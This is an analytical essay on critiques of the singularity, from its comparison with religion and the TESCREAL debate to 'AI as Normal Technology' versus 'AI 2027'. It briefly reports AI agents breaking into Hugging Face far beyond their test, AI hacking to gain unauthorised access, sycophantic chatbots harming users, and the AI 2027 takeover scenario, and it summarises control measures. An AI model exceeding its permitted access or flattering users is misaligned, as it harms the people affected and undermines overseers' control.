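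Pastors in her childhood kept announcing new dates for the Rapture, so she had reason to be wary of predictions like Kurzweil's, but his seemed different because he had Moore's law to support them. She then turned to Bostrom's argument that we may live in a computer simulation, and soon wondered whether she could pray to whoever was running it. In a later book, which The Marginalian (2023) quotes, she calls her interest in Kurzweil "a kind of transference" that let her go on thinking about the theology she had left.

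Her testimony is good evidence of her own experience but not of how common that experience was, since former evangelicals are more likely than other readers to notice the likeness and write about it. She reports that most transhumanists are atheists who see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment.

Kurzweil's own statements are mixed evidence for the religious reading. Geraci points out that Kurzweil has called his work a spiritual quest and written of the need for a new religion. Kurzweil has also said that he hopes to recreate his dead father from letters and other records, which seems to reflect grief more than religious belief. But in *The Singularity Is Near* he denied having looked for a substitute for faith, and said he began studying trends to time his inventions.

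A few people have founded actual churches. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* discusses one, Way of the Future, and concedes that many who imagine godlike machines may be half joking.

The idea that people believe in the singularity because they fear death can be tested in at least one way. If it is true, believers should expect the singularity just in time to save themselves, a suspected pattern that Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign of this pattern. Both men were close to the singularitarian movement, but their data were public. They did find that over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to excite people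 but too far off for a mistake to embarrass anyone soon.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Even if all three claims are correct, the singularity could still happen. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", and some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported the faint radiation that a hot early universe should have left behind, which made Lemaître's religion irrelevant to the question.

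In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci doubts the singularity because it resembles earlier apocalyptic visions, none of which has come true. He grants that Kurzweil and Moravec, unlike the ancient prophets, can point to progress that anyone can measure, in computing. His remaining objections don't depend on the comparison with religion. He argues that exponential growth cannot last and that better email software is a long way from godlike machines.

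A better answer from critics is that the comparison with religion can explain mistaken beliefs, even if it cannot prove that a belief is mistaken. Someone who needs a prediction to be true will tend to be too sure of it and to explain away its failure. Sherbert (2024) warns of this in *Transhumanism*, a dissertation on what he calls a "religion without religion". He thinks transhumanists have inherited a fixed expectation of a saving event, and with it too much confidence that technology will solve the problem of death.

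Richard Jones, the physicist who criticised Drexler's nanomachines, makes a similar argument in *Against Transhumanism* (2016). He traces the movement's hopes to Fedorov's Russian followers and the Marxist scientist J. D. Bernal, but he objects mainly to faith in technology as a single force that moves forward by itself. Computing has advanced quickly while medicine and energy have moved much more slowly, and all of them depend on what governments and companies choose to fund. He thinks people who trust in such a force stop asking who is doing the work. The religious comparison is useful here because it gives critics a specific error to look for.

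### The argument on LessWrong

Members of the Rationalist community have discussed the comparison for years, and some accepted part of it. One LessWrong poster said that some enthusiasts were behaving very religiously, and cited a Facebook group called Singularity 2045, which asked members to send messages about the coming event to friends or strangers at 8:45 p.m. (20:45) on the first of every month. A commenter was less bothered by this than by people who used the singularity as an excuse to underachieve and called it their retirement plan. Another said that if singularitarianism was a religion, it was the only one with a plausible mechanism. A third noted that religions also have worship, weddings, funerals and instruction for children, which most singularitarians do without.

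The sharpest criticism from inside the community came from a user called taw. He grouped the singularity with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said that such beliefs had a success rate of zero. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out and ignoring its details. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky objected that taw was using it to dismiss the subject without looking at the arguments.

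A record with no successes still leaves some chance of success. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky later used against Chollet, a hundred failures and no successes give the next case a chance of 1 in 102. The estimate also depends on which class of past cases is chosen. *Meta question here*, a comment on LessWrong, argues that even a slight change of class reverses the verdict. Taw had dismissed cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, as one more promise of eternal life, but the commenter could equally class it with techniques for prolonging a patient's life, many of which worked. Similarly, farming and industry each brought what people of an earlier age would have called a new world, although hardly anyone prophesied them.

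Another LessWrong writer suggested treating the resemblance to religion as real evidence but counting it only once. Suppose someone gives a singularity this century a 50% chance, then learns how much it sounds like the Rapture. If false predictions are four times as likely as true ones to sound that way, the person's estimate should fall to 20%. Hearing the comparison again is no reason to lower it further. The factor of four is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but this seems the right way to use the resemblance.

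### What happens when dates fail

William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, taught that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. When the day passed, some decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven. If singularitarians treat dates the same way, we should expect them to move missed dates without explanation or redefine what was supposed to happen.

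In his 1993 paper, Vinge mentioned a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making the same promises for thirty years, and he dated his own forecast to between 2005 and 2030 so that he could not push it back. That window has about four years left. In 2007 he gave a talk on what the future might look like if the singularity never came. He was less careful in the 1993 paper when he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023, because nobody can say for certain whether they had the means.

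If 2030 passes without a superhuman intelligence, Vinge will have been wrong by his own standard. Altman and Hassabis already use "singularity" for the present period, and Vinge's admirers may be tempted to adopt that meaning and say that it arrived on time, much as Miller's followers reinterpreted his prediction after it failed.

Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by then, under rules the two men published. Pastors who predict the Rapture rarely commit to such explicit terms. But keeping the same date through more than 25 years of surprises in AI may reflect good judgment or an unwillingness to learn, and it will be hard to tell which until 2029. Kurzweil did change his date for the larger transformation he expects. In 1999 he predicted that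 people and machines would have merged by 2099, and in 2005 he put the singularity in 2045, though the books containing these predictions do not describe quite the same event.

Kurzweil's smaller predictions are more revealing because their dates have passed. He graded his own forecasts for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct. Volunteers whom Armstrong recruited through LessWrong later graded his forecasts for 2019 and found more than half of them plainly false. The scores aren't directly comparable because they cover different predictions, but Kurzweil grades himself generously. The critics have a point about overconfidence, and people in the Rationalist community did much of the work to establish it.

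Predictions that AI is far away deserve the same treatment, and many have been wrong. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the next year's survey, that date was 2047, while the date for the full automation of every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap shows that the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question.

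Forecasters can be overconfident for ordinary reasons, and nobody attributes these errors to a hidden theology. This weakens the case for a religious explanation of Kurzweil's mistakes. Skeptics can avoid being proved wrong by giving no date, as Klainerman does when he speaks only of the foreseeable future. Allen and Greaves took more of a risk in 2011 by writing that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

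In 1979 Hofstadter also risked a prediction, guessing that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. He accepted that he had been wrong after Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. In 2023 he said that language models had shaken his belief that machines as intelligent as people were very far off, and that he found the change frightening.

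## The TESCREAL critique of ideology and power

Gebru and Torres also compare the pursuit of superhuman AI to a religion, but their main complaint is about power. They argue that a rich and well-connected movement whose ideas are rooted in eugenics started the race to build such machines, and that it uses the promise of a wonderful future to excuse the harm it does now. Gebru helped lead Google's AI ethics team until 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", once defended the movement. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, they recall speaking at longtermist organizations and being a "true believer" until about the end of 2019.

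### Seven names and five claims

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. Émile Torres, who coined it with Timnit Gebru, explains in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that they needed a short name because telling the story of AGI otherwise took so many long words.

- Transhumanism is the wish to overcome human biology with technology.
- Extropianism is an optimistic form of transhumanism from the late 1980s that looks forward to indefinite lifespans and continual self-improvement.
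- Singularitarianism is the expectation of a singularity that people should help to steer.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, is the hope that intelligence will spread through space and remake the universe.
- Rationalism is Yudkowsky's movement for better reasoning and decisions.
- Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is one of our most important moral tasks.

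Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. It makes five claims:

1. The seven movements share people, ideas and history, so it makes sense to discuss them together.
2. They descend from twentieth-century eugenics and keep many of its prejudices.
3. They drive the race to build AGI.
4. They use talk of safety and a vast future to excuse harm to people living now.
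5. Researchers should instead build systems for defined tasks, which they can test.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone who knows nothing about cosmism might still prefer AI systems that engineers can test.

### How well the seven fit together

*The Great Idolatry*, an essay hostile to the acronym, lists five things that Gebru and Torres think the movements share: historical roots, present-day members, hopes for a technological utopia, intellectual influences and discriminatory attitudes. Shared membership is the easiest to check. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, posted to the Extropians' mailing list and supplied much of the reasoning behind longtermism. Yudkowsky was on the same list before he founded the Rationalist community, many of whose members became effective altruists.

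The most detailed reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, much as American Republicans and Democrats both take elections and free speech for granted. But Brennan writes that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs as if they held them all. Effective altruists often worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and some give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets.

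Cosmism fits the TESCREAL grouping worst. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist. But Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010.

Gebru and Torres have an answer to the charge that they lump people together. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* and its accompanying notes present their paper as a study of the ideologies behind the race, and add that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds every view. This answer works better for the paper than for Torres's later writing. Torres's reference entry *TESCREAL* describes a single movement that goes back to the early 1990s and has become enormously influential since about 2015. The evidence supports a history of a small circle whose leading members knew one another, but it shows little about what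 an effective altruist in Nairobi or a Rationalist in Berlin believes.

The transhumanist James Hughes objects to the TESCREAL critique from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, he and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, call the acronym a left-wing conspiracy theory that groups together philosophies with incompatible principles. On Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and possible alternatives. Hughes has long argued for a democratic transhumanism, in which governments regulate enhancement technologies for safety and make them available to everyone.

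Hughes's example shows that a person can want longer lives and better brains without wanting billionaires to rule. It is a weaker answer to Gebru and Torres's argument about power, since socialists like him don't run the AI companies. "Conspiracy theory" is the wrong name for a claim about people who met at public conferences and published their views.

### The argument from eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children or which traits the children inherit. Francis Galton named it in 1883. In the first half of the twentieth century, American states sterilised tens of thousands of people whom officials judged unfit, and Nazi Germany sterilised hundreds of thousands before it turned to murder. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they distinguish this first wave from a second, which began when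 genetic technology gave parents new ways to choose their children's traits.

Julian Huxley connects transhumanism with first-wave eugenics. His 1957 essay spread the word "transhumanism", and he was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres point to Bostrom for more recent attitudes. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' list, he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity, he listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, but he thought this danger unlikely because measured IQ was rising and genetic engineering would soon let parents choose.

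Gebru's research institute, DAIR, goes further in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its introduction to the paper. It traces the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to eugenics, and finds that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people are still widespread in the movement to build AGI.

An idea's ancestry proves little unless it shows up in what people now believe or do. Huxley was also the first director of UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and few people think less of wildlife conservation because of him. Galton introduced the idea of regression to statistics, and social scientists of every political view now use it.

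Some evidence supports the critique's link between these movements and eugenics. Bostrom's email shows that racist ideas about intelligence circulated among people who later became influential. Some transhumanists and Rationalists also favor choosing embryos partly for predicted intelligence. They reply that nobody is forcing parents, and that coercion was what made the old eugenics programs monstrous. The difference is important, but critics still fear that parents would be pressured to choose, or that a society that screened out disabled people would value them less. None of this shows that a wish to build AGI comes from eugenics, since a programmer can admire intelligence in machines without ranking people by it.

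*The Great Idolatry* turns the method on the critics. Its author, who also posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers like Gebru and Torres have inherited a tradition of their own:

1. During the Reformation and its aftermath, Jesuits and royalist Anglicans attacked Calvinists for believing in predestination and for neglecting ritual, beauty and established institutions.
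2. Conservatives used similar arguments against the Enlightenment and the French Revolution.
3. Artists and literary scholars took them up in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to defend the humanities against science and the market.
4. After the 1960s, activists on the left adopted them, often without knowing where they came from.

The author gives this tradition an acronym too, R9PRESENTATIONALism, and reasonably asks why people who praise religious diversity should think it damning to call singularitarians religious. But the history is much too broad to be convincing. It includes Heidegger, psychoanalysis, care ethics and most of the modern arts, and the author admits to oversimplifying and to being no expert. Gebru and Torres at least name people who joined several of the movements they describe, while no comparable Jesuit link connects the critics with the seventeenth century. Still,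 if this ancestry is irrelevant to whether Gebru and Torres are right, the same reasoning should apply to Huxley and AGI.

### Who started the race, and three hard cases

The claim that these ideas drive the AGI race is better supported. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran, and Thiel became an early investor in their company. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Much of Anthropic's early money came from Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who both supported effective altruist causes. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

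The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder, but this does not address the point about history. John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed in 1955 to make machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence, more than thirty years before the Extropians. So the seven movements did not invent the goal, but they helped revive it when most researchers had turned to narrower problems, and they found people willing to fund it.

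Yudkowsky is a hard case for the TESCREAL critique because he wants governments to stop the development he helped to start. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wants to speed it up. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, he wrote that slowing AI down will cause preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. Gebru and Torres put both men in the TESCREAL bundle. DAIR quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists have visions of the future "more or less identical" to those of accelerationists, who want as few restrictions on AI as possible.

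Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises. Both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will decide much of the future, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. The TESCREAL bundle therefore helps explain why they argue in the same terms, but it doesn't help predict what either will do about AI, which is what matters to anyone the technology harms. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so is much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on policy. Andreessen's views also have a simpler explanation, since his firm invests in AI companies.

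The third case is an engineer who took a job at an AI company for the salary and has never read any of this. Brennan notes that many people in tech, including many who work on AI, have never heard of these ideologies. Gebru and Torres can accept that, because employees work towards goals that someone else set. But the engineer's case also shows how little the race now depends on ideology. Huang, who dismisses talk of a singularity, sells chips to everyone in the race, and technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI because they expect customers. Even if every founder gave up transhumanism, their investors would still want a return. The third claim is fairly convincing about how the race began but much less so about what keeps it going.

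### A vast future and present harm

Bostrom supplied the calculation that worries Torres most. In 2013 he took 10^16 as a cautious estimate of how many people could live on Earth in future if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would then be worth:

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

That is a hundred times the value of saving a million people. The table shows how much of this conclusion comes from counting future people.

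| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives, counting 8 billion people alive now | Expected lives, counting 10^16 future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| A millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |

Torres asks what someone who reasons like this would refuse to do. If the goal is paradise for trillions, almost any harm to people now could seem justified.

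Brennan replies that people in these movements don't reason like this in practice. They worry about AI because they expect it within decades and think the danger is substantial, not because they multiply a tiny chance by an enormous number. Philosophers among them treat arguments from tiny probabilities as a paradox to solve. Large effective altruist funders split their money between present and future people, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs. Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, committed an enormous fraud, but the movement condemned it.

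The first row of the table supports Brennan. If AI adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction in our lifetimes, preventing that would save an expected 80 million lives, without counting anyone unborn. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone in 30 years will put it ahead of climate change, whatever they think about future generations.

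The other rows support Torres. As the probability shrinks, the interests of present people soon fail to justify much sacrifice, but those of future people still justify almost any. Perhaps few longtermists want to use the argument that way, but it sets no limit, and Brennan admits that they find it hard to say where they draw the line.

The critique lacks evidence that the argument caused particular harms. In 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text to make ChatGPT safer. This fits the charge that companies neglect people while promising to benefit humanity. But clothing companies also found cheap labor abroad without a theory about trillions of future people.

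Brennan also attacks Torres's alternative. Torres has written that people may need to slow or halt technological innovation, and has called for an end to economic growth. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on ventilators, and points out that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96% now. This is a strong objection to stopping all innovation, but it doesn't apply to the 2024 paper, which asks researchers to build different AI systems rather than give up technology.

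### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics who never use the word TESCREAL agree that fear of extinction draws attention away from biased software, lost jobs and fake images. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public judgments of risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The article disagrees, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This principle is a reason to discuss extinction even if doing so distracts people from current harms, but it doesn't address whether the distraction occurs.

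Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this directly. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in 2024:

- In February, they surveyed 3,000 Americans.
- In May, they surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- In June, they surveyed 4,800 Americans.

The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would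 matter.

As intended, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. But they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In every group in the June study, people rated those harms as more likely than existential ones.

In May, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing (p = 0.051). In the larger June study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. The May result is therefore a reason to run another test, but it does not show that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms.

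The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes beyond the evidence in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

Participants in the experiments read five headlines, which differs greatly from following the news for years. The experiments also measured what the public thought soon afterwards, whereas Gebru and Torres are concerned with companies, governments and researchers. A person can rate two dangers highly at the same time, but a minister who spends a day at a summit on extinction cannot use that day to deal with housing software that discriminates. To test for that kind of distraction, someone would have to compare research grants, parliamentary time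 and regulators' budgets before and after talk of extinction reached the people who allocate them.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a survey that tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to move people to action, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners who lead with extinction may therefore win less support than they could, even if their message doesn't make anyone stop caring about jobs.

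### Systems with a defined task

Gebru and Torres conclude by asking researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures. An engineer who knows what a system is for can specify the conditions it will operate in, test it under those conditions and tell when it has failed, but nobody can write such a specification for a machine meant to do everything.

Gebru's own research illustrates this. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These narrow systems still discriminated, but because their task was clear, two researchers could measure the fault and companies could try to correct it.

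AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia quotes, describes it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while ARC Prize defines it by how well a system learns. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that pursuing such a goal makes it harder for researchers to explain what counts as good science and who should decide what AI is for. The July break-in at Hugging Face also supports the case for defined tasks, because the agents' general skills let them go far beyond the test OpenAI had set them.

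However, a defined task does not make a system safe. In 2022, scientists at a small American drug company reversed the goal of a program that normally steered drug designs away from toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. People can also ask general systems for help with work that no designer foresaw, which makes these systems useful as well as hard to test.

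Yudkowsky unexpectedly agrees with Gebru and Torres on this claim. In 2023 he wrote that, if he could write the laws himself, he might exempt systems trained only to solve problems in biology from a worldwide halt. He fears that a general system would kill everyone, while Gebru and Torres fear that it would entrench discrimination and private power, but a government could adopt the same rule for either reason.

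### Carrico and Becker

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, made many of the critique's political arguments before the acronym existed. He had written for the institute that Hughes directs, then became one of the movement's harshest critics on his blog, Amor Mundi. From about 2007 he attacked what he called superlative futurology, which turns ordinary hopes for medicine, computing and cheaper goods into superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance. He saw this as an extreme form of the advertising promise that a product will change your life.

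Like Richard Jones, Carrico objected to treating technology as a single force. He stressed the struggles over who pays for each technology, who bears the risk and who benefits. A new cancer drug may extend many people's lives or only those of the rich, depending on patents and public insurance, and predictions of immortality don't help anyone decide between those outcomes. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* makes a similar argument about "up wing" thought, in which technology is a way out of the quarrel between left and right. It finds this thinking highly influential in the largest technology companies and the American government.

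Carrico's argument holds even if some of the superlative predictions come true, because someone would still own the machines. His division between practical and superlative technology has held up less well. In 2007, a program that wrote most of a leading company's code would have sounded superlative to many people, but Anthropic says Claude now writes most of its code. A critic who dismisses the largest claims as advertising may be late to prepare for the ones that prove true.

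Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, brings these criticisms to a general audience in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that an ideology of technological salvation appeals to billionaires because it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, justifies the endless growth of their businesses, and promises to free them from every limit, including death.

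Becker's criticism is strongest on space. Elon Musk wants a city on Mars to protect humanity from disaster on Earth. Becker answers that Mars has toxic soil, almost no air and dangerous radiation, so Earth would be easier to live on even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. This argument addresses the plan and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Musk.

He is less persuasive on AI, where he relies on the vagueness of "intelligence" and the faults of language models. Many of those faults have since diminished, and a vague concept can still describe something dangerous. Software that breaks into other companies' systems is worrying even without a definition of general intelligence. His account of why billionaires like these ideas also doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down the industry that would make those billionaires richer.

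Becker proposes taxing very large fortunes out of existence. He can defend the tax whether or not superintelligence is possible, because he objects to a few people having so much say over everyone's future. The tax would slow the AI race less than his emphasis on billionaires suggests, because most of the money for data centres now comes from public companies with millions of shareholders.

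## AI as a normal technology

Becker wants to change who owns AI, which assumes people can still decide what happens to it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend that assumption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually while people stayed in control.

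Two weeks earlier, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a well-known Rationalist blogger. The timing was a coincidence, but many readers now treat the two works as the main opposing views of AI's future.

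### A description, a prediction and a recommendation

Narayanan and Kapoor pack three claims into the phrase "AI is normal technology":

- As a description, it means that today's AI is a tool, not a new kind of being.
- As a prediction, it means that AI will change the economy and society over decades, even if the technology itself improves quickly.
- As a recommendation, it means that governments and companies should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and keep people in control of it.

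The recommendation makes the prediction harder to test. If companies gave AI systems dangerous powers and a disaster followed, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people had ignored their advice. Their forecast of slow economic change is easier to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a "normal" technology can still be important, and they expect AI to automate most mental work in the long run, as industrial machines automated most physical work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that a normal technology can also be unpredictable. Few people foresaw what cars or social media would do to society, and the harm some users have suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about job losses in particular occupations, surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press, all of which can happen without a superintelligence.

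"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't say what will follow the world it describes. It argues that someone living at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories, but not for computers. This modesty is reasonable, but the paper doesn't say when its forecast ends, so a critic who expects a singularity in 2060 may not be contradicting it.

### From invention to diffusion

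The prediction of slow change depends on separating what AI can do in a laboratory from what people do with it. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides with the same title for a World Bank conference, uses software to illustrate four stages:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies build it into a product, such as a code editor.
3. Early adopters try it, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves.
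4. People and institutions adapt to it, and software might become extremely personalised.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and daily life, happens in the last two stages. Benchmarks measure only the first. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but answering exam questions is a small part of a lawyer's work.

Turning a method into a reliable product can also take years. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

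Factory electrification shows how long adaptation can take. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion to every machine. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shaft. They gained little, because the machines still had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft had to turn even when only one machine was in use.

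The large gains from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. This required new buildings, new ways of managing production, and different hiring and training. The economic historian Paul David found that almost 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station, in 1882, and a clear rise in productivity. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and a little over half by the early 1920s.

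A company that gives every clerk a chatbot but keeps the same forms, approvals and meetings is like a factory that has bought one large motor. The comparison gives good reason to expect a delay, but one shorter than 40 years, because factory owners had to wait for old buildings and machinery to wear out, whereas an office can use AI on the computers it already has.

### Control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They argue that capable systems need not become powerful, because people decide what those systems can access. Many safety researchers focus on alignment, which means giving an AI goals that match human intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power of a system whose goals might be wrong.

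"AI as Normal Technology" takes most of its methods for controlling AI from ordinary engineering. A program should have access only to the files and tools its task requires. Engineers can monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install the equivalent of a circuit breaker that stops it when something goes wrong. The paper opposes having a person approve every action, since that person would soon approve everything without looking. It predicts that supervising AI will become a large part of many jobs.

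Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to deliberate misuse. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, so training it to refuse suspicious requests gives limited protection. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people regardless of who wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, to nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on releasing models for anyone to download. They think nonproliferation would fail because knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread, and that it would concentrate power in a few companies whose mistakes would affect everyone. But they admit that making AI widely available could make an uncontrollable superintelligence more dangerous, so their policy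 depends partly on their forecast that AI will be a normal technology.

### The reply from *AI 2027*

The case against a rapid transformation rests on four premises:

1. Most institutions adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are costly.
2. The need for real-world experience limits how fast AI can learn, and in some fields people with good tools are already close to the best possible performance.
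3. People can control AI without first solving alignment.
4. AI that improved its own design would still face obstacles in the outside world.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes all four. Alexander and his colleagues reply that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors can open ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to buy a sepsis tool, and one study found that 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. The American military signed $800 million of contracts with AI companies in 2025, more than a year before it does so in the *AI 2027* scenario.

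Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access to a tool shows little about how people use it. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. This is a good reply about economic growth, which depends more on the typical user, but Alexander is right to look at the boldest users when judging danger, because a single careless company or army could cause a disaster.

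Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to gather experience safely on real roads. Alexander and his colleagues note that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They infer that the cars took so long because AI learns inefficiently, which engineers may be able to fix. Teenagers have already spent years learning how people and objects move, but an AI system could also draw on earlier training. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that real-world learning is slow holds up better for drug trials and economic policy, which need the kind of lengthy experiments that Kelly described.

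Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander's group sees no reason why human performance should be the limit. It says people in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but researchers later found amateurs who beat them, and then ways of combining forecasts that did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this supports their view, because they count people's tools as part of human ability.

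Alexander and his colleagues discuss control using a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens. A good password protects you from ordinary criminals, but it will not help if the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, wants you dead. They say alignment means not making such an enemy in the first place. They assume that the AI already has the resources of a state, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent. But a system good enough at hacking might obtain access that nobody gave it.

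Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system that misunderstands instructions to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. The AI Futures Project cites Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in July 2025, and the company soon put it back online. This is strong evidence that a company may skip the testing Narayanan and Kapoor count on, though Grok could do little except post.

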